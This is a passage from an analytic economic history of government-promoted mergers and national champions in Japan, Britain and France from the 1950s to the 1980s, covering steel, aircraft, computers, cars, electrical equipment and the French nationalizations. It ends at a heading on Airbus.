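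Ninety economists signed a protest, arguing that competition did more than size to produce new technology. The two companies made 34 per cent of Japan's steel, according to Time's *Japan*, and would have dominated the markets for heavy rails, tinplate and foundry iron. The Fair Trade Commission made them reduce their share of these products, and they also had to transfer 1.8 per cent of their equipment to two smaller rivals, Nihon Kokan and Kobe. They merged in 1970 to form Nippon Steel, the world's second-largest steelmaker. Rivals had hardly objected, and Time reported that some hoped a more concentrated industry would end the swings in steel prices. That should have worried the commission, because rivals gain from a merger that keeps prices up but have little reason to welcome one that lets a competitor sell more cheaply.

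However, *Assessing the Consequences of a Horizontal Merger and its Remedies* (Myojo and Ohashi, 2010) estimates that the merger of Yawata and Fuji into Nippon Steel raised prices by only 0.2 per cent, while cutting the cost of making an extra tonne by 4.1 per cent. Myojo and Ohashi used data from 1960 to 1979 to estimate how each large steelmaker's costs depended on its equipment, how buyers responded to prices, and how firms reacted to each other's investments. They then simulated the industry without the merger. Nippon Steel had little room to charge more because buyers could turn to small mills that melted scrap in electric furnaces.

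By these numbers, the merger easily passes Williamson's test, because such a small price rise does almost no damage. It narrowly fails the stricter American standard because prices still rose slightly. These estimates depend on a model that has to separate the merger's effects from those of two oil crises and a decade of new technology. Still, they are some of the best evidence that a government-backed merger cut costs.

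Nippon Steel also became more cautious about investing. Yawata and Fuji had made 45 per cent of the large steelmakers' investment before the merger, but the new company made 31 per cent afterwards. Each rival's average share rose from 14 to 17 per cent. The firms had tended to match each other's investments before 1970, but afterwards the rivals expanded when Nippon Steel held back, which improved their efficiency. Myojo and Ohashi also find that the transferred equipment would have done more good if Nippon Steel had kept it, and that requiring the transfer cost the economy 21 billion yen a year.

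Integration took time after Yawata and Fuji merged in 1970, as it had at the British Aircraft Corporation. People compared the two companies' cultures to oil and water, according to The Shashi's *Integrating the two-headed giant after the Yawata–Fuji merger (1970)*, and managers chose to reconcile them slowly instead of reorganising at once.

### One aircraft company and too many chemical plants

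Japanese firms did once accept a single company backed by the state. In 1959 the government and six aircraft makers set up the Nihon Aircraft Manufacturing Corporation to develop an airliner, the YS-11. The makers kept their own businesses and became its subcontractors. By the 1967 financial year the state had put up 54 per cent of the corporation's capital.

Shimamoto explains that the makers went along with it because they depended on military work, which made up nearly 89 per cent of the industry's output in 1959, and did not want to risk their own money on airliners. The corporation paid them their costs plus a profit, at the same hourly rates as the defence agency, so none of them had a reason to make parts more cheaply or to find out what airlines wanted. The YS-11 first flew in August 1962, but the corporation did not set up a sales department until the following February, with ten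 employees. In the 1970 financial year alone it lost 14.5 billion yen. The makers argued that the government should cover the losses, because they had only followed instructions.

This was a bad way to pay suppliers, but competing companies might not have done better. The Occupation had banned aircraft production in Japan for seven years after the war, and the new industry had to compete with experienced foreign makers. Britain had competing airframe groups in the 1960s, and most of their airliners sold poorly too.

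In petrochemicals, MITI tried to limit the number of firms by setting a minimum size for new plants. It raised the minimum for ethylene, the industry's main raw material, from 40,000 tonnes a year in 1960 to 300,000 in 1967. The established producers supported this because they expected it to deter newcomers, but the newcomers built large plants, and several of the older companies added second ones. Some companies found ways around the rules. One built a small plant for the stage that MITI regulated and large plants for the later stages, then asked permission to add capacity at the regulated stage to match. When demand fell in the 1970s, the industry had far too much capacity.

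Shimamoto blames the minimum size for making firms invest more than they would have chosen to. But MITI and the producers had also overestimated future demand. The newcomers' eagerness to build gives some support to MITI's fear of excessive competition, even though its remedy made things worse.

### Computers in pairs

In 1960 MITI also proposed a single state-backed company to make computers. The Ministry of Finance was reluctant to subsidize many separate firms, and subsidies to one company would have been easier to justify. The computer makers refused because they wanted to run their own factories and sales.

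MITI settled for state-subsidized joint research by three of the makers, each of which went on producing its own machines. A leasing company set up jointly in 1961 bought computers from seven makers and rented them to customers, because few Japanese firms could afford to finance rentals as IBM did. When a customer returned a machine, its maker had to buy it back at its remaining book value. A company that made poor computers therefore still lost money on them, whereas the aircraft makers had passed the YS-11's losses to the state.

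The pressure to merge returned in 1970, when IBM released a new range, the System/370. The following year, the government decided to open the computer market, and the Ministry of Finance again objected to financing six separate companies. MITI asked the companies to form groups. By November 1971, Fujitsu had paired with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki Electric.

The firms accepted because the subsidy was large and they gave up little for it. Each pair set up a research association to develop a new series of computers, but the companies remained separate businesses with their own boards. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* puts the subsidies from 1972 to 1976 at about 57 billion yen in total. Shimamoto gives that amount for each pair, but the museum's figure fits better with the original budget of 34.1 billion yen over three years,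 which at the same annual rate comes to about 57 billion over five.

All three pairs brought out their new machines from 1974 onwards. When the market opened fully in April 1976, the flood of foreign computers that some had expected did not arrive. But the Japanese makers had mostly caught up before 1971. Foreign machines made up 79 per cent of deliveries by value in 1961, and by 1968 Japanese ones had overtaken them in the home market. In 1970 IBM still had the largest share of installed computers, at 31.9 per cent, but Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC together had 43.9 per cent. The pairs may have helped these firms hold that position against the System/370, but they cannot explain how the firms reached it. The IBM patents and the leasing company came before the pairs, and so did public buyers' preference for Japanese machines. In 1963 the national universities had twenty Japanese computers and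 one foreign one.

### How much credit MITI deserves

Johnson's book made MITI the model of a "developmental state", a state whose officials steer industry towards growth. The record partly supports this view. The ministry kept foreign cars out until Japanese ones could compete, and it obtained IBM's patents for the whole industry. In the 1964 financial year, importers could buy cars from most countries almost without limit, but foreign models still took less than 3 per cent of the market.

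The opposing view is that Japan gained because firms refused to merge. Shimamoto concludes that industries sometimes did best when MITI's plans failed and companies made their own decisions. The smaller carmakers are good evidence for this. At official hearings in 1973 on strict new exhaust limits, Toyota and Nissan said they would struggle to meet the 1975 standards in every model, while Honda and Mazda said they could meet them early. The three-group plan would have prevented Honda from making cars.

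Independence was also risky. Mazda had built its cars around an engine that used a lot of fuel, and it nearly went bankrupt after the oil crisis of 1973. Its bank led the rescue, with the implicit backing of the Ministry of Finance. The carmakers had also turned down mergers in a protected market that was growing very fast, where even a weak firm could expand for years. Handley Page refused to merge in a shrinking industry whose main customer was the government, and it closed. Honda's success is therefore weak evidence of what happens to firms that refuse to merge in a small market.

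Okazaki takes a position between the two. He thinks industrial policy helped Japan become a rich country, but only because other people stopped MITI when it went too far. He credits cheap loans, tax relief and temporary protection, and counts the plan to consolidate the carmakers among the ministry's excesses. He therefore largely agrees with the critics about mergers, and the car industry's record supports him. Steel is the main exception, but the two steel companies had chosen each other.

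His account also depends on somebody being able to stop the ministry in time, which did not always happen. Imported oil had been much cheaper than Japanese coal since 1958, yet MITI kept its target of 55 million tonnes of coal a year until 1966. It accepted the industry's decline only after years of complaints from companies that had to buy the coal.

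## Britain's Industrial Reorganisation Corporation, 1966 to 1971

In 1966 Harold Wilson's Labour government set up the Industrial Reorganisation Corporation (IRC), a public body, to arrange mergers across British industry. It had a staff of about thirty and could draw on up to £150 million. It helped to create British Leyland in cars and an enlarged General Electric Company (GEC) in electrical engineering, and it supported the merger that formed the computer maker ICL. The IRC placed no orders, so it could not threaten firms with the loss of work as the Ministry of Aviation had. It relied on money, persuasion and its influence with officials who could hold up a merger or let it through.

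### A public merchant bank

Ministers believed that many British firms were too small to compete abroad, and that nobody was looking for the mergers that would help the country most. Merchant banks arranged plenty of takeovers, but usually only when a client asked. Michael Stewart, the minister who introduced the bill, thought a bank would soon give up if it met opposition, while the IRC could persist. Hansard records that he expected most of the difficulties to be personal and rooted in an industry's history.

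Businessmen ran the IRC. Its first chairman was Sir Frank Kearton, the head of the textile company Courtaulds, who took no salary. His successor, Sir Joseph Lockwood, came from the electronics and music company EMI. *The IRC at large* (Davenport, 1969) noted that by 1969 the deputy chairman was Lord Stokes, who was also running British Leyland. The IRC had lent British Leyland £25 million.

Ministers could give the IRC general directions but could not tell it to merge particular companies, according to Hansard. The IRC needed a minister's request only for schemes that affected a single firm. Parliament fixed the £150 million limit and had no vote on individual deals.

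The IRC also had a way around merger control. Under an act of 1965, the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for competition, could send a large merger to the Monopolies Commission for investigation. Douglas Jay, the Board's president, told MPs that the IRC's mergers would have no exemption, according to Hansard (1966). But the IRC would show him each plan early and drop any that seemed to need an investigation. Stewart could therefore promise that none of its mergers would go to the Commission. This meant that officials settled in private a question that the Commission might otherwise have examined.

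### How it arranged a deal

The bearings merger, in which Pollard walked out of the talks, took the IRC eight months from its board's decision to the final agreement. The IRC first studied the industry and found that a British worker produced just over £2,000 of bearings a year and a European worker about £3,000. It blamed the gap on too many firms making too many types. In September 1968 its board decided that the three British-owned makers should merge. In November the IRC invited their chairmen to let an independent accounting firm examine all three, so that they could negotiate from common figures. When progress slowed in January, the IRC made its bid for one maker's parent company. Stacey thought that by backing its judgement with money, the IRC became both judge and jury.

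The IRC also wanted to keep part of the industry in British hands. Skefko, a subsidiary of the Swedish company SKF, had been considering a merger with Ransome and Marles, the firm the IRC had chosen to lead its own group. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology at the time, later defended the choice by saying that SKF had bought up Italy's bearing makers and that their exports had then ceased. The Conservative MP Jock Bruce-Gardyne replied that this story was false and that the IRC had not corrected it. Benn said he could not speak on that point (Hansard, 1971).

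In 1968 the IRC took sides in a contested takeover. The Rank Organisation had bid for Cambridge Instruments, whose board thought the price too low and preferred another partner. George Kent, another instrument maker, made a rival offer, partly in its own shares. The IRC declared its support for Kent and bought shares in both companies. This seems to have raised the value of Kent's offer, as an MP complained (Hansard, 1968). A writer in The Spectator (1968) objected that the IRC had asked what would be best for Kent.

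Kent won, and the IRC was left with about a quarter of Kent's shares. It had paid £6.5 million for them, and by July 1971 they were worth £3.5 million, according to Hansard. The IRC had risked this public money to beat a private bidder, though the fall in the shares' value does not prove that the merger was a mistake.

The IRC had less success in the paper and board industry, where no company wanted to lead. Davenport reports that the industry's trade association did not take up the IRC's recommendations, and that the IRC complained of the association's "predilection for talk."

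### GEC, AEI and English Electric

In 1966 Britain had three large makers of electrical equipment: Associated Electrical Industries (AEI), English Electric and GEC, which is unrelated to today's General Electric in America. AEI's sales were more than 50 per cent higher than GEC's, but GEC earned 18.7 per cent on its capital and AEI only 6.1 per cent. Arnold Weinstock, GEC's managing director, had raised its profits through strict financial control.

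Gandy and Edwards, in *Enterprise vs Product Logic*, used the IRC's files to reconstruct how the three merged. In January 1967 the Department of Economic Affairs, the ministry that oversaw the IRC, described an industry with 15 makers of large transformers and 40 to 50 makers of smaller ones. The department preferred to regroup the industry by product, so that each company would specialise. Merging whole companies would be quicker, but officials feared that each merged company would still make too many products. The IRC nevertheless chose to merge whole companies.

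The idea that GEC should bid for AEI came from the IRC's managing director, Ronald Grierson, and the IRC paid a merchant bank for the first studies. Weinstock replied that he was "reluctant to contemplate the task" but could see the national benefits.

AEI's board fought the bid with its own plan. It proposed to merge its telephone equipment business with that of STC, a subsidiary of the American company ITT, its turbine business with English Electric's, and its transformer business with those of GEC and a third maker. This was close to what the department had first wanted, but the IRC's board heard that it covered only 20 to 25 per cent of AEI's business. The Ministry of Technology also disliked STC's American ownership. In November 1967 AEI's shareholders accepted a higher offer from GEC.

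The IRC helped GEC at almost no cost to itself. It persuaded the Board of Trade not to refer the bid to the Monopolies Commission. It also persuaded a Scottish electricity board to release £7 million it was withholding from GEC over faults and delays at a nuclear power station. In return, the IRC guaranteed the board up to £250,000 for further repairs.

In August 1968 Plessey, a maker of telephone and electronic equipment, bid for English Electric. It planned to keep the electronics and sell the heavy electrical businesses to Hawker Siddeley. The IRC preferred GEC because it reckoned that 70 per cent of GEC's products overlapped with English Electric's, which left more duplication to remove. It also trusted Weinstock more than Plessey's managers. Its staff had decided by 2 September to support GEC, the day before their last meeting with Plessey. Gandy and Edwards also found that an IRC official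 who interviewed the industrialist Sir Jules Thorn reported his disapproval of Plessey's bid but left out his attacks on Weinstock. GEC and English Electric announced their merger on 6 September, and the Board of Trade again chose not to refer it.

The new GEC employed about 230,000 people. Weinstock abolished the group-wide planning committees and made the head of each business answer directly to him. In 1969 a GEC manager told the IRC that GEC was now effectively 180 medium-sized companies, none of which would export unless the profit margin satisfied Weinstock. GEC closed English Electric's export office in Japan, and Weinstock turned down a $12 million order for telephone equipment from Central America because the margin was too small. Anthony Crosland, by then President of the Board of Trade, wrote that if GEC's exports were likely to fall substantially, Weinstock and his colleagues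 had "consistently lied to us."

The government's own aims also conflicted. An IRC official expected Weinstock to close the most efficient of GEC's transformer factories, because it was in London and the others were in areas of high unemployment.

Gandy and Edwards conclude that the IRC confused the size of a company with the scale of its production. The 180 companies are good evidence for this, since making telephones does not reduce the cost of making turbines. But nobody tried AEI's or Plessey's plan, so Gandy and Edwards cannot show that either would have worked better. GEC also did well for its shareholders. The Independent later called it the success among the IRC's mergers, and described British Leyland, ICL and the bearings group as commercial disasters for many years. GEC declined only after the 1990s, when it sold its main businesses and bought telecommunications companies shortly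 before their value collapsed. Blaming the 1968 merger for that makes little sense. The stronger criticism is that ministers wanted exports but had no way to make GEC pursue them after the merger.

### British Leyland

When the American company Chrysler moved to take over the carmaker Rootes in 1966, ministers feared that foreign firms would dominate the British industry. The IRC first encouraged the two main British-owned groups, Leyland and the British Motor Corporation (BMC), to cooperate on exports. In 1968 it helped arrange their merger. Leyland was a successful truck maker that also owned Triumph and Rover. It took over the larger BMC, which made Austins and Morrises, and the combined company employed 250,000 people, according to *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019).

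British Leyland had about 70 factories and too many similar cars. Its MG and Triumph sports cars competed for the same buyers, as did its large Rovers and Triumphs. It also had thousands of piece rates, which paid workers by the item, so changing a model or moving production to another factory meant bargaining with the unions again. In 1971 Benn cited the factories and piece rates to explain why the company was already in difficulty. His explanation was right, but the IRC could have identified both problems before the merger.

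Benn was sure that the British-owned car industry would have faced disaster if the companies had stayed apart. That may be true of BMC, but it is less convincing for Leyland, which had been doing well. Christopher Tugendhat, a new Conservative MP, pointed out that BMC had itself been formed by a merger, of Austin and Morris in 1952, and had ended up in the hands of a smaller company. By 1975 British Leyland was running out of money, and the government rescued it by nationalising it. Without the merger, ministers might have had to rescue BMC several years earlier, but Leyland's truck business might not have needed rescuing.

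### ICL and Stoneman's test

In 1968 the Ministry of Technology, with the IRC's support, led the merger of International Computers and Tabulators (ICT) with the computer businesses of English Electric and Plessey to form ICL. ICT had already needed £5 million of public money in 1965, and Benn said the company would have failed without that money. The state took shares in ICL and appointed a director. The ministry gave this aid under a separate statute, so Parliament had to approve it, unlike the IRC's own investments. ICL had 35,000 employees and was the largest computer company outside the United States. It benefited from a "Buy British" policy for government computers.

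The main argument for the merger was that one large company could keep up with American technology. Stoneman (1975), in *Merger and Technological Progressiveness*, tested this by checking whether British computers became cheaper after 1968 relative to American machines of similar quality. He used prices because he thought they depended mainly on technology.

To compare machines of different sizes, he first estimated how the price of IBM computers introduced between 1960 and 1975 varied with their speed and memory:

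*log P = −0.393 log C + 0.706 log S + 0.804 G*

Here *P* is the price in thousands of pounds and *S* is the maximum memory in thousands of bits. *C* is the cycle time in microseconds, the shortest interval between two uses of the memory, so a lower figure means a faster machine. *G* is 1 for machines introduced from 1960 to 1964 and 0 for later ones. By this equation, doubling the memory raises the price by about 63 per cent, and halving the cycle time raises it by about 31 per cent. A machine of a given speed and memory cost more than six times as much in the early period as later.

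Stoneman then used the equation to calculate what IBM would have charged for each of 65 British machines. He compared these figures with the actual prices and tested whether ICL's machines compared better with IBM's than its predecessors' machines had.

The answer depended on how he compared prices. In one version he let British prices rise with the size of the machine at their own rate. ICL then showed no improvement, even when he allowed it two years to develop new machines, and British prices showed a slight sign of having become worse after 1967. In the other version he assumed that British prices rose in proportion to IBM's. ICL's machines then cost about the same as IBM's, while those of earlier British makers other than Elliott had cost roughly 60 per cent more. But that equation explained only 11 per cent of the variation in relative prices. Its assumption also conflicts with the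 first version, in which British prices rose only about half a per cent for each one per cent rise in IBM's.

Stoneman found a slight hint of improvement. He concluded that British makers had kept pace with the Americans since 1960, but he found no strong evidence that merging had changed their relative performance. He also found no sign that Honeywell's machines improved after it merged with General Electric's computer business in 1970.

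He still defended the ICL merger. ICL's new range of computers would cost an estimated £160 million to develop, far more than earlier ranges, and the company could not raise that much without the state. He thought the government would never have paid several companies to develop competing machines, but it gave ICL £50.4 million between 1968 and 1975. On this view, the British makers would have fallen behind if they had stayed separate, so just keeping pace was an achievement.

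The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about ministers that his price data cannot test. Japan's government did subsidise several makers, funding three pairs of them from 1972. British ministers had a weaker industry to support, but funding only one company was still their choice.

The most serious other limit of Stoneman's measure is that it leaves out software. Many people in the industry thought IBM's software was better, so a British machine that matched IBM's on price, speed and memory could still have been worse value. Stoneman expected the omission to cause little bias, partly because manufacturers supplied less software with their machines after 1968 and partly because users wrote much of their own. The omission casts more doubt on his finding that British makers kept pace than on his comparison of ICL with its predecessors, which would be wrong only if the software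 gap had changed. He also suspected that IBM kept some new technology off the market until a rival challenged it, in which case IBM's prices understated its lead.

Profits raise another doubt. From 1969 to 1974 ICL's pre-tax profit was between 2 and 8 per cent of turnover, while that of IBM's British subsidiary was between 18 and 29 per cent. ICL's margin was about the same at the end of the period as at the start, so it had not kept its prices down by giving up more and more profit. But IBM, unlike ICL, could have cut its prices a long way and still made a profit.

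The merger did not produce a lasting gain in market share either. ICL's predecessors had 34.4 per cent of the British market by value in 1966. ICL had 49.4 per cent in 1969 but 32.9 per cent in 1973, while IBM's share fell from 43.2 to 27.7 per cent and then recovered to 39.7 per cent. Stoneman drew no firm conclusion from these figures because government buyers favoured ICL and customers with IBM software had a strong reason to stay with IBM.

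Fujitsu bought control of ICL in 1990. Fujitsu had also received subsidies, but without merging, though it had a larger home market than ICL.

### Abolition

The Conservatives had promised in their 1970 manifesto to change the IRC drastically, but not to abolish it. Its abolition, announced that October, surprised both the City and industry, according to The Spectator's *Death of IRC*. John Davies, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, told MPs in January 1971 that he had looked for a way to keep it. The people he consulted thought it would be useless without money, and he could not find private investors to replace the state. By then the IRC's investments came to between £120 million and £130 million.

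Davies argued that British firms were already merging in large numbers and needed time to absorb the results. He also thought it irrational for a public body to lend on easy terms to companies such as British Leyland while the government was restricting credit for everyone else. Benn replied that the loans were meant to protect important investments from the credit squeeze.

Tugendhat objected that the IRC had seen the advantages of size but overlooked the difficulty of merging. His best example was I.G. Farben, the German chemical company that the Allies broke up after the war. Three competing successors became some of the most profitable chemical companies in the world. This is good evidence against a single national champion, but not against size, since all three were themselves large.

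Benn insisted that the IRC's method had "rested solely upon consent." The IRC could not compel anyone to merge, and shareholders could have turned down each offer. But AEI's board had opposed GEC's bid, and Pollard's board had tried to join a different partner. In both cases the IRC used its money or influence to help the other side.

Benn also complained that Britain was closing the IRC just as other countries were copying it. France had set up a similar body in 1970. Stacey noted that the Conservatives' own Industry Act of 1972 let ministers support mergers again.

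## French national champions, 1963 to 1986

While the IRC used money and persuasion to arrange mergers in Britain, the French state had stronger tools. It owned the largest deposit banks and ran the monopolies that bought telephones, power stations and trains. From 1966 it used cheap credit and public contracts to combine private firms into one or two large groups in each major industry. In 1982 it bought many of those groups outright.

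### Why de Gaulle wanted large firms

Ministers were reacting partly to American takeovers. Chrysler took control of the carmaker Simca in January 1963. Later that year General Electric tried to buy into Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, which was running out of money. The government refused and looked for French rescuers, but they did not provide enough money. In May 1964 the government approved a deal that let General Electric take over Bull's operations. The French computer industry then became "almost non-existent", according to Bull's own history.

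The policy also had a military motive, because in the mid-1960s the United States refused to license the export of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. French firms expected more competition at home too, because the six members of the common market were due to remove their last industrial tariffs against each other in July 1968.

The Fifth Plan (1966–1970) called for one or two French groups of international size in most major industries. The plan did not bind private companies, so ministers had to offer them incentives. Under a planning contract, the state promised money to a company or a whole industry that agreed to merge, invest or close old plants. Much of the money came as cheap loans from a Treasury fund, the Fonds de développement économique et social (FDES).

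### The Plan Calcul

De Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry, in 1966. A new agency was to form a company out of private firms' computer businesses, finance its products and make government departments use them, as the economist Élie Cohen explains in *Industrial Policies in France* (2007).

The result was the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which began work at the end of 1966. It combined two small computer makers, CAE and SEA. CAE belonged mainly to the electronics company CSF and the electrical group Compagnie Générale d'Électricité (CGE), while SEA, the smaller of the two, belonged to the Schneider group. Bull stayed outside because General Electric now controlled it, so CII had to compete with Bull as well as IBM.

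The government wanted CII to build a powerful scientific computer without any American technology. CII's private shareholders preferred to sell commercial computers, which had many more buyers. One of the company's first large machines was an American design built under licence. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history that draws on the programme's archives, finds that the government had hoped to avoid an arsenal system, in which the state funds a product, directs the work and buys the result, but ended up doing all three.

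The state bought only a small share of France's computers, so its orders could not keep CII going. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, a venture to produce a common range of computers. Unidata promised the three companies a much larger market without a merger. But Siemens was the strongest partner, and CGE, one of CII's main shareholders, competed with Siemens in electrical equipment and disliked the alliance.

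In 1975 the French government abandoned Unidata and approved a merger between CII and Honeywell Bull, the former General Electric business. Time described this as the second American takeover of a French computer firm in two decades. The computer scientist Herb Grosch wrote in his newspaper column, *Herb Grosch meint*, that CII had bought control of Honeywell Bull. Grosch was formally right, since French shareholders held 53 per cent of the merged company. But the merged company kept using Honeywell designs, and the Plan Calcul had been meant to end that kind of dependence. CII's chief executive resigned in protest. By then, Grosch wrote, CII had received hundreds of millions of dollars of government money.

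Like ICL in Britain, the merged company stayed well behind IBM in its home market. The end of Unidata also damaged relations with German companies. Ten years later, in a report for the Sénat (the upper house of parliament) titled *Rapport d'information sur le contrôle des entreprises publiques*, Blin, Chamant and colleagues (1985) noted that some people blamed CGE for the failure. They linked the failure to CGE's inability to reach an agreement with Siemens on digital mobile telephones.

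### Steel

The steel industry signed a planning contract with the state in 1966. *Rapport sur le projet de loi de finances rectificative pour 1978* (Blin, 1978) reports that the FDES lent the industry 2.7 billion francs towards an 8 billion franc investment programme, which was meant to close old furnaces and raise capacity from 22.7 to 26.1 million tonnes a year. The contract also provided the framework for mergers that created three large groups: Usinor, Sacilor and Creusot-Loire. According to *Usinor Sacilor*, the firms that became Sacilor had more than 60,000 workers in 1968 and made a third of French steel.

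The steel companies made the planned investments but cut only 8,800 of the 15,000 jobs they had promised to cut. Between 1970 and 1975 they added 9,400 workers, although the next national plan had called for a reduction of 4,000. About a quarter of the industry's plant was still old and inefficient. In 1975 French steelmakers needed 10.8 hours of work per tonne of steel, compared with 7.7 in West Germany.

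Nippon Steel invested more cautiously after its merger, but the French groups borrowed heavily to expand. Blin thought they borrowed partly because the families who controlled them did not want to sell shares to outsiders. A later report for the Sénat criticised the industry's stubborn pursuit of higher tonnage after 1966. The state was also at fault for holding down steel prices for years. Researchers at a Paris university estimated that the price controls cost the companies 12.9 billion francs, while the state's cheap loans were worth only 5.6 billion to them.

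World demand for steel collapsed in 1975. The three main groups lost 13.7 billion francs in three years, and by the end of 1977 the industry's debts equalled 111 per cent of its annual sales, compared with 22 per cent in Germany. The government's 1978 rescue plan covered more than 30 billion francs of debt. It cut the interest on FDES loans to 0.1 per cent for five years, and creditors exchanged part of what they were owed for shares. The new shareholders would control at least 67 per cent of Usinor and Sacilor. Most of them were public bodies or state-owned banks, so the state gained control without a formal nationalization.

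The mergers did not cause the slump, which hit steelmakers everywhere. But the groups had closed too few of their old plants, and closing them was the main way a merger could save money.

### The nationalizations of 1982

François Mitterrand, a Socialist, became president in May 1981 after promising to nationalize the largest industrial groups. Parliament passed the nationalization law on 18 December. It covered five industrial groups, 36 banks and two finance companies. The industrial groups were CGE and Thomson in electrical goods and electronics, Saint-Gobain in glass, Rhône-Poulenc in chemicals, and Péchiney-Ugine-Kuhlmann in aluminium, chemicals and special steels. The state separately took over Bull, a majority of the missile maker Matra, and CGCT, a telephone maker that had belonged to the American company ITT.

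That same evening 174 senators referred the law to the Constitutional Council, according to the Sénat (1982). On 16 January the Council accepted the nationalizations but struck down the formula for compensating shareholders. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1982), the record of debates in the lower house, sets out the new formula. For each listed company, the state took the highest monthly average of the share price between October 1980 and March 1981, added the dividend paid in 1980 and increased the total by 14 per cent for inflation. The holder of a share with a highest monthly average of 200 francs and a dividend of 10 francs would receive 239.40 francs.

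The change raised the gross cost of the listed companies by 6.3 billion francs, to 35.1 billion. The net cost would be somewhat lower because public bodies already held some of the shares. The first bill, according to the Sénat, provided for payment in state-guaranteed bonds, and the government kept this method. The Council also saw no reason to exempt three banks with ties to cooperatives and mutual societies, so the government's new bill covered 39 banks. The final law is dated 11 February 1982. The senators' challenge had won shareholders a better price and delayed the takeover by only a few weeks.

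### Moving businesses between firms

Once the state owned the groups, it could rearrange them. It wanted each to concentrate on one trade and be the national champion in it. Péchiney kept aluminium, while its special steels went to Sacilor and its chemicals mostly to other state companies. Péchiney's former chairman said he had tried to shed these businesses before 1982 but had lacked government support. Blin and colleagues, who criticized the nationalizations, agreed that common ownership had made such changes easier.

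They thought the policy much more dangerous in electronics. Saint-Gobain had bought into both Bull and the Italian office equipment maker Olivetti, and hoped to build a European computer group. The French government made Saint-Gobain withdraw, and Olivetti then formed an alliance with the American telephone company AT&T.

In telephones, the state reversed its earlier policy. In 1976 it had brought Thomson into the industry to take over foreign-owned makers. Ericsson of Sweden, for example, cut its share of its French subsidiary from 51 to 16 per cent by selling to Thomson, according to an article from that year reproduced by Histelfrance (2025). This gave the telephone administration two large French suppliers, CGE and Thomson. In 1983 Thomson agreed to transfer its telephone business to CGE in exchange for some of CGE's electronics businesses.

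The telephone administration, CGE's main customer, had always opposed relying on a single French supplier, because that supplier would have the upper hand in negotiations. But CGE wanted the merger, and Thomson needed to get rid of a business that was losing money. Blin and colleagues concluded that CGE had used the state's power as its shareholder to overrule the state as its customer. In Britain, by contrast, ministers had used the state's power as a customer, through aircraft orders, to make firms merge.

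The merger disrupted both companies' sales networks and left customers unsure which products would survive. French export orders for telephone exchanges fell from 2.7 billion francs in 1983 to 1.6 billion in 1984, but a one-year drop is weak evidence that the merger hurt sales, because orders depended on a few large contracts. The senators also feared that CGE would struggle to find foreign partners, but at the end of 1986 CGE took control of ITT's telephone equipment business. The combined company, Alcatel, became one of the world's largest telephone equipment makers.

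### Losses and privatization

The net results of the companies, in millions of francs, were:

| Company | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGE | 557 | 586 | 638 | 662 | 797 |
| Thomson | 502 | −170 | −2,208 | −1,251 | −35 |
| Rhône-Poulenc | −1,947 | −335 | −844 | 68 | 1,924 |
| Saint-Gobain | 909 | 438 | −592 | 249 | 323 |
| Péchiney | 607 | −2,506 | −4,600 | −463 | 546 |
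| Bull | 180 | −449 | −1,351 | −625 | −489 |
| CGCT | −145 | −8 | −325 | −555 | −998 |
| Usinor and Sacilor | −3,261 | −7,138 | −8,341 | −11,066 | −15,539 |

The figures overstate how quickly the newly nationalized groups recovered. New managers had a reason to put as many losses as possible into 1982, when they could blame their predecessors. Transfers of businesses also moved losses elsewhere. Péchiney gave up more than a quarter of its sales, including most of its loss-making activities. The oil company Elf's chemical subsidiary, which took over much of Péchiney's chemical business, lost about 1.3 billion francs in 1983. Thomson's accounts for 1984 included only 180 million francs of losses from telephones, although the telephone business and its subsidiary reported losses of 492 million and 374 million francs.

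The state also put in new capital. Thomson received 1.35 billion francs between August 1982 and July 1984, and its contract with the state promised 1.72 billion for 1985. Such contracts carried no penalties, and the government sometimes paid late or replaced promised capital with loans, which made it hard for companies to plan. The government had justified nationalization partly by saying that private owners sacrificed the future to immediate profit, but in 1983 it told most of the groups to break even within two years.

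The conservative government that took office in March 1986 sold Saint-Gobain that year and CGE in 1987, but suspended further privatizations after the stock market crash of October 1987. Thomson, Bull, Péchiney, Rhône-Poulenc and the steelmakers remained state-owned until the 1990s. Matra bought CGCT's public telephone business in partnership with Ericsson, which gave France a second supplier alongside Alcatel. CGCT had lost about 3 billion francs and more than 2,000 jobs since its nationalization, according to a minister's answer to the Assemblée nationale.

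### Cohen's explanation

Cohen argues that French industrial policy worked when the state could control the market for a product. In what he calls a "grand project", a public agency develops a technology with a national champion, and the state finances the early work and keeps foreign firms out. A public service then buys the product in large quantities for a national network. The champion gains the experience and income to sell abroad, and then tries to escape state control. His main examples are telephones, nuclear power and high-speed trains. He also includes aircraft, where the state merged its own companies to form Aérospatiale in 1970.

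Computers did not fit this pattern, because businesses bought most of them and could choose IBM. CII's shareholders also wanted different products from those the government was funding. Steel fits his explanation too, since the state could lend to the mills but could not find them enough customers.

Public purchasing alone did not guarantee success, however. Cohen himself counts the state-directed projects in cable television, satellites and Minitel (an information service using terminals on telephone lines) among the costly failures. He also credits the successful projects with dropping French technologies that did not work well enough. In nuclear power, the state electricity company replaced the French gas-cooled reactor with an American design under licence. That willingness to buy foreign technology may have mattered as much as guaranteed orders.

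Japan's computer makers are harder for Cohen to explain, because they also sold mainly to private customers yet held their home market against IBM. Japan had restricted imports and made IBM share its patents, whereas France let IBM compete. Cohen says protection was impossible in computers, but also that the French state did not want to limit IBM. Japan's experience suggests protection was possible, at least for a time. France would have had to make its businesses pay more for worse machines, however, and might have broken its trade commitments. Control of the market therefore explains the French results better than the state's role as a customer does.

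The successes are also better evidence for state purchasing than for mergers. France expanded its telephone network rapidly from 1974, but the state had more than one supplier for most of that expansion, and CGE and Thomson merged their telephone businesses only near the end. Nuclear power is stronger evidence for a single champion, because in 1975 the state chose one reactor builder, Framatome, which could then make long runs of nearly identical reactors. Cohen judges that the policy worked on the whole, but concedes that nobody knows how these industries would have developed without it.

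## Airbus and European aerospace, 1967 to 2026

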